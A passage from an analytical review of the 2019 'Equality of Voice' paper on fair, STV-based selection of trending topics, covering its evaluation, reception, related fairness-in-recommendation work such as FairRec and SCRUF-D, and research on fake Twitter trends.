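The Adressa data would have allowed a similar test. The team could have hidden part of each reader's history, estimated the ballots from the rest, and checked whether the chosen list included the hidden stories that the reader had spent longest on. They could also have shown users the competing lists and asked which they preferred. Without either test, the satisfaction figures show that the voting rules work as intended on the estimated ballots, but they are weak evidence that people would like the lists. The demographic results are better evidence, because the data on gender, race and age do not come from the ballots.

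### How much does STV add?

PLV* is much simpler than STV* because it counts only first choices. Yet on Twitter, like STV*, it satisfied over 70% of users and selected almost nothing that they disliked. Half of the tags that either method selected over the month were selected by both. If the two methods selected the same number of tags, each shared two thirds of its tags with the other. On these measures, most of the gain on Twitter comes from giving every user a ballot, and little comes from transferring votes.

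STV*, however, selected tags that were less demographically biased and more consistently in the top tenth of users' ballots. It also guarantees proportional representation, which PLV* does not. The satisfaction score does not test this, because it measures only whether each person got one liked item, not whether large groups got their share of the list.

*Two-Sided Fairness in Non-Personalised Recommendations* (Mondal, Bal and colleagues, 2020), a later study with Patro as a co-author, also found a small difference between STV and first-choice counting. It used 865 Adressa articles and 63,260 readers, and again filled in the missing preferences with NMF. STV had a satisfaction score of 0.894, against 0.878 for first-choice counting. These scores may not come from the printed formula, which averages the share of the list that appears in each reader's top ten. Bloc voting picks the ten articles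 found in the most top tens, so it would have to come first by that formula, but its score was 0.856.

### Does an estimated ballot give someone a voice?

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that estimating silent users' preferences is better than leaving the choice to the few who post. They also point out that Facebook and Twitter already use inferred preferences to order people's feeds. Using the same inference for the shared list of trending topics would extend a familiar practice.

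Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, support the first part of this argument. They deny that absent voters have consented to whatever the others decide, since people may miss a vote through illness or an emergency. They propose giving each person a program that learns their preferences from their past votes and votes only when they are absent. In simulations with 20 voters, this kept results about as fair as full participation until people missed more than half the votes. As absence approached 100%, the programs had too few votes to learn from and fairness declined. Twitter's silent users are close to that extreme. The accounts they follow provide data when votes are scarce, but following an economist is much weaker evidence of what someone wants on a national list than a past vote would be.

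Some evidence suggests that estimates help the people least likely to take part. Majumdar and colleagues found that AI ballots did more to restore the original result when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced voters at random. This matters in Aarau, where only 1,703 of 14,310 eligible citizens voted, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). But the "abstainers" in Majumdar and colleagues' experiment were voters who resembled non-voters, for instance in having weak digital skills or little interest in politics. The researchers could not compare the estimates with the wishes of real non-voters, who left no ballots.

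Even an accurately estimated ballot differs from a vote, because the silent user does not know it exists and cannot correct it. The user may also have stayed silent because none of the topics seemed worth promoting. The ballots count equally but vary in quality, since the method has more information about someone who follows 50 experts than about someone who follows two. Silent users are therefore closer to being represented in an opinion poll than to having a voice. That may still be fairer than ignoring them, provided the estimates are good. A site could make estimated ballots more like votes by letting users see, change or withdraw them.

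## How the paper was received and what followed

Other researchers have cited *Equality of Voice* fairly often, but few seem to have built on its voting method. OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, had counted 80 citations by June 2026:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 27 | 4 | 4 |

A citation count shows that researchers knew of a paper, but not whether they used its method, disputed it or only listed it as related work. It also includes self-citations. The yearly figures may also be unreliable. A third of the citations date from 2023, and the fall from 27 to 4 is so steep that gaps in the index may explain part of it.

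There is no known replication of the Twitter test and no known detailed critique by independent researchers. No website appears to have adopted the method.

### How surveys treat the paper

Several large surveys of fairness in recommendation leave the paper out. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a monograph by Michael Ekstrand, Robin Burke and two others, lists a different paper by Chakraborty, on the sharing economy. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) lists only later work by Chakraborty's team.

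One reason may be that many researchers in the field study a different question. In *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021) deal with rankings of people, such as university applicants, and ask whether the ranking is fair to them. They think the concept of fairness applies mainly to data about people. Chakraborty and colleagues rank hashtags and want to treat the voters fairly.

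The omission is more surprising in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura and colleagues, 2021), which does cover ways to combine many people's preferences into one list. One of these methods adds items one at a time, each time choosing the item that satisfies the most people not yet satisfied. A person is satisfied once the list contains a set number of items from near the top of their ranking. If that number is one, this measure is almost the same as the satisfaction score from the Twitter test. The method would therefore have been harder for STV* to beat than the ones Chakraborty and colleagues chose, though it does not guarantee large groups their share of the list.

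*Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey by independent researchers, cites both "Equality of Voice" and the 2017 study of trend promoters. Some of its criticisms of the field as a whole fit "Equality of Voice" well. Most researchers test their methods on stored data and very few ask users what they think, which is also the main weakness of the Twitter and Adressa tests. Many also equate bias with unfairness without explaining why a particular bias is unfair or how they know what an unbiased result would look like. By the measure in "Equality of Voice", a tag about breastfeeding would count as biased because most of its users are women, but listing it is not unfair to men.

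The survey also complains that researchers treat fairness as a purely technical problem and seldom draw on the social sciences. This applies less to this paper, which takes its criteria from social choice theory. The survey adds that combinations of characteristics, such as being both black and a woman, have been largely overlooked, and names a 2023 study as an exception. The 2017 study had already measured such combinations among trend promoters, so even people who listed it seem to have paid little attention to its results.

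A different objection applies to the 2017 study, in which the team used Face++ to label individual people. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* advises researchers not to use statistical inference this way, and the monograph points instead to work that estimates group differences from background statistics.

### The 2022 review led by Patro

*Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) is a critical review of research on fair ranking. Patro, its first author, also co-wrote "Equality of Voice". The review cites the 2019 paper in two passages on manipulation, as a source on how people use fake accounts to hijack popular trends. It does not present the paper's voting method, STV, as a remedy. The review covers only fairness to providers, meaning the people or companies whose items a site ranks, so STV is outside its scope.

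Some of the problems that Patro and colleagues find in other methods also affect this one. They object that most researchers define fairness for a single list at a single moment, although early exposure can make an item more popular later. This clearly happens with trending lists, since people post about a topic because they saw it there. STV* would weaken the effect but not remove it, because a listed tag whose use keeps rising would still have a better chance of reaching the next shortlist.

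The review also warns that a rule guaranteeing exposure to every item rewards providers who upload copies. STV is less vulnerable because it guarantees places to groups of voters, and copying a hashtag adds no voters. A copy could still win a place if the original tag had a large following. If slightly more than two elevenths of users ranked a tag first and its copy second, STV would elect the tag, transfer the surplus votes to the copy and elect that too, giving one topic two places. Without the copy, the surplus would have gone to those users' next choice.

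### The authors' later work

In 2019, Chakraborty and colleagues announced plans to extend the work to personalised news recommendations and to elections that run continuously instead of at fixed intervals. They do not seem to have published either extension in that form.

Four of the five authors did turn to personalised lists in *FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020), but they dropped the election. The paper deals with platforms that connect customers with producers, such as shops or musicians. A platform that shows each customer only the best matches may give a few producers nearly all the attention. FairRec therefore makes a promise to each side:

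- Most producers get at least an equal share of the available exposure, rounded down. If 1,000 customers each see ten items and there are 500 producers, that share is 10,000/500 = 20 appearances.
- No customer would prefer another customer's list to their own after removing some one item from the other list. Economists call this envy-freeness up to one item.

Customers' preferences are again estimates. The tests used Google reviews of local businesses and Last.fm listening records, not news, according to the dataset table in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*. The loss in recommendation quality was small.

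*FairRec* computes recommendation lists for all registered customers at once, as a shop might for a mass email. It suggests that a site could adapt the method for live use by including only the customers who are active at that moment, and leaves a fully live version to future work. Including only active customers would exclude the silent users whom the 2019 paper wanted to include, but the reasons for including them are weaker here because an absent customer does not need a personal list. A national trending list affects what other people and journalists talk about even while a user is away.

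Patro, Chakraborty, Ganguly and Gummadi came closer to addressing the question of time in another 2020 paper, *Incremental Fairness in Two-Sided Market Platforms*. They propose that platforms phase in changes to their algorithms so that producers do not suddenly lose exposure. The proposal does not give voters a say over a series of lists, however.

Continuous elections would have been worth pursuing, because a guarantee that applies to each list separately can leave the same group without a place every time. A group with 5% of users is too small to be guaranteed any of the ten places in a 15-minute cycle. Its proportional share of the 960 places in a day's 96 cycles would be 48, but STV run separately in each cycle does not guarantee it even one.

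*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* describes a method by other researchers that uses the results of one round in the next. It gives each item a score of (1 − α) × average satisfaction + α × the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. The weight α is the gap between the most and least satisfied members in the previous round. If their satisfaction was 0.9 and 0.2, α is 0.7, and the next choice depends mostly on the least satisfied person. This suits a group of friends choosing films. Among millions of users, any item will have somebody who dislikes it, so a trending list would need to track the satisfaction of groups instead of the least satisfied person.

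The closest sequel to "Equality of Voice" is the 2020 study of Adressa articles by Mondal and colleagues, which measured both user satisfaction and the political balance of the chosen articles. The voting rules satisfied users but produced lists with a high ideological bias, and the researchers concluded that the rules were unsuitable on their own for a platform that wants balance. This is a limit of the 2019 approach but not necessarily a fault, because if most readers lean one way, a list that represents them proportionally will too. A site has to decide whether to represent its readers or balance the news.

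### SCRUF-D: fairness concerns as voters

Robin Burke, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, leads the best-known effort to bring voting into recommendation. His group's system, SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic), produces personalised lists. Its voters are software "fairness agents" rather than users, and each agent represents one concern, such as exposure for small film studios.

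*Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) describes how the system works. Each agent has a measure of how fairly the system has treated its concern over a recent period, a measure of how well the agent suits a particular user, and a way to rank items. When a user asks for recommendations, the system assigns some agents to that user. An ordinary recommendation algorithm ranks the items by the user's predicted taste, the assigned agents rank them by their concerns, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

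Suppose the algorithm ranks three films A, B, C and the agent for small studios ranks them C, A, B. Under the Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second, A gets three points, C two and B one. The user sees A first, as before, but C moves from last place to second. If small studios have had plenty of exposure lately, SCRUF-D may not assign that agent. It therefore takes past lists into account, unlike the method in "Equality of Voice".

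Chakraborty and colleagues want voting to give millions of users equal power over one list, so they need a proportional rule. In SCRUF-D, voting lets a handful of agents, chosen by the designers, bargain over one person's list. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) names Borda, Copeland and Ranked Pairs as its voting rules. The last two are based on head-to-head comparisons, and none of the three guarantees proportional representation.

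SCRUF-D does not seem to be based on the 2019 paper. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* traces it to a simpler system by Nasim Sonboli and colleagues. The two projects do share a source, Burke's 2017 paper *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, which is cited by Chakraborty and colleagues and by *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023).

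By 2026, SCRUF-D had become a more common point of reference. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* calls it the work closest in spirit to its own, and reports that the SCRUF-D studies found a tension between fairness and accuracy, with the balance depending on the voting rule. The paper did not compare its method with SCRUF-D, because that would have required designing and calibrating agents for each of its four datasets. *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, a 2026 blog post, adds that people still have to choose which concerns get an agent and how to measure fairness, and that the harder test will be moving from research data to large commercial systems.

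### Auditing a list without knowing the rule

Other researchers now treat choosing content for a website as a standard example of a multi-winner election. One result is a method from Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters's *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026), which estimates each voter's influence from only the voters' preferences and the winners. It could have helped with Twitter's secret rule for choosing trending topics because it doesn't require knowing the rule.

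They imagine that each winning item costs one unit of money and that voters pay only for winners they approve of. The supporters of a losing item can't have more than one unit left between them, or they could have bought it. They then look for budgets that fit the result, and a large budget means that the voter had a lot of influence.

Suppose a list includes a hashtag that only two users approve of, while 100 users approve only of one unlisted tag. If the two like nothing else, they must have paid an average of 0.5 each. The 100 have at most 0.01 each on average, so the two had at least 50 times as much influence per person. A researcher could apply the same test to Twitter's real trends by counting the top ten tags on each estimated ballot as approved. The result would depend on how good the estimates are, as it does for STV*, but it would show which users the list neglected and by how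 much.

### Fake trends and X's current list

The strongest later evidence that a few accounts can control trends comes from Turkey. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2021), Tuğrulcan Elmas, Rebekah Overdorf and colleagues describe an attack in which many accounts tweet a keyword among random words at the same moment, then delete the tweets almost immediately. Twitter's algorithm counted the tweets but ignored the deletions, so the keyword trended with hardly any visible tweets containing it.

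The team searched an archived sample of tweets from 2015 to 2019 for this pattern of random words and quick deletion. They found more than 19,000 fake trends and about 108,000 accounts that had taken part, some of them hijacked from real users. The attacks accounted for nearly half of the leading daily trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten trends worldwide. Chakraborty and colleagues had inferred from low support that trends were easy to manipulate, and the team found that people were manipulating them on a large scale.

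STV* would have made these attacks much harder. All 108,000 accounts together come to only 8% of the quota for an electorate of 15 million, so a keyword would also need votes from real users. A much simpler defence against this particular attack was to stop counting deleted tweets.

After Twitter became X in 2023, its help page continued to describe trends as chosen by an algorithm that favours topics popular now over those that have been popular for some time. By default, the algorithm tailors the list to each user's location, interests and the accounts they follow. It also groups hashtags about the same topic, which should reduce the vote splitting criticised in the 2019 paper. The page gives no formula, and the only role it mentions for people who post nothing is that their interests affect their own lists. Users can still choose a location and see its untailored trends, but most people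 no longer see this shared list first.
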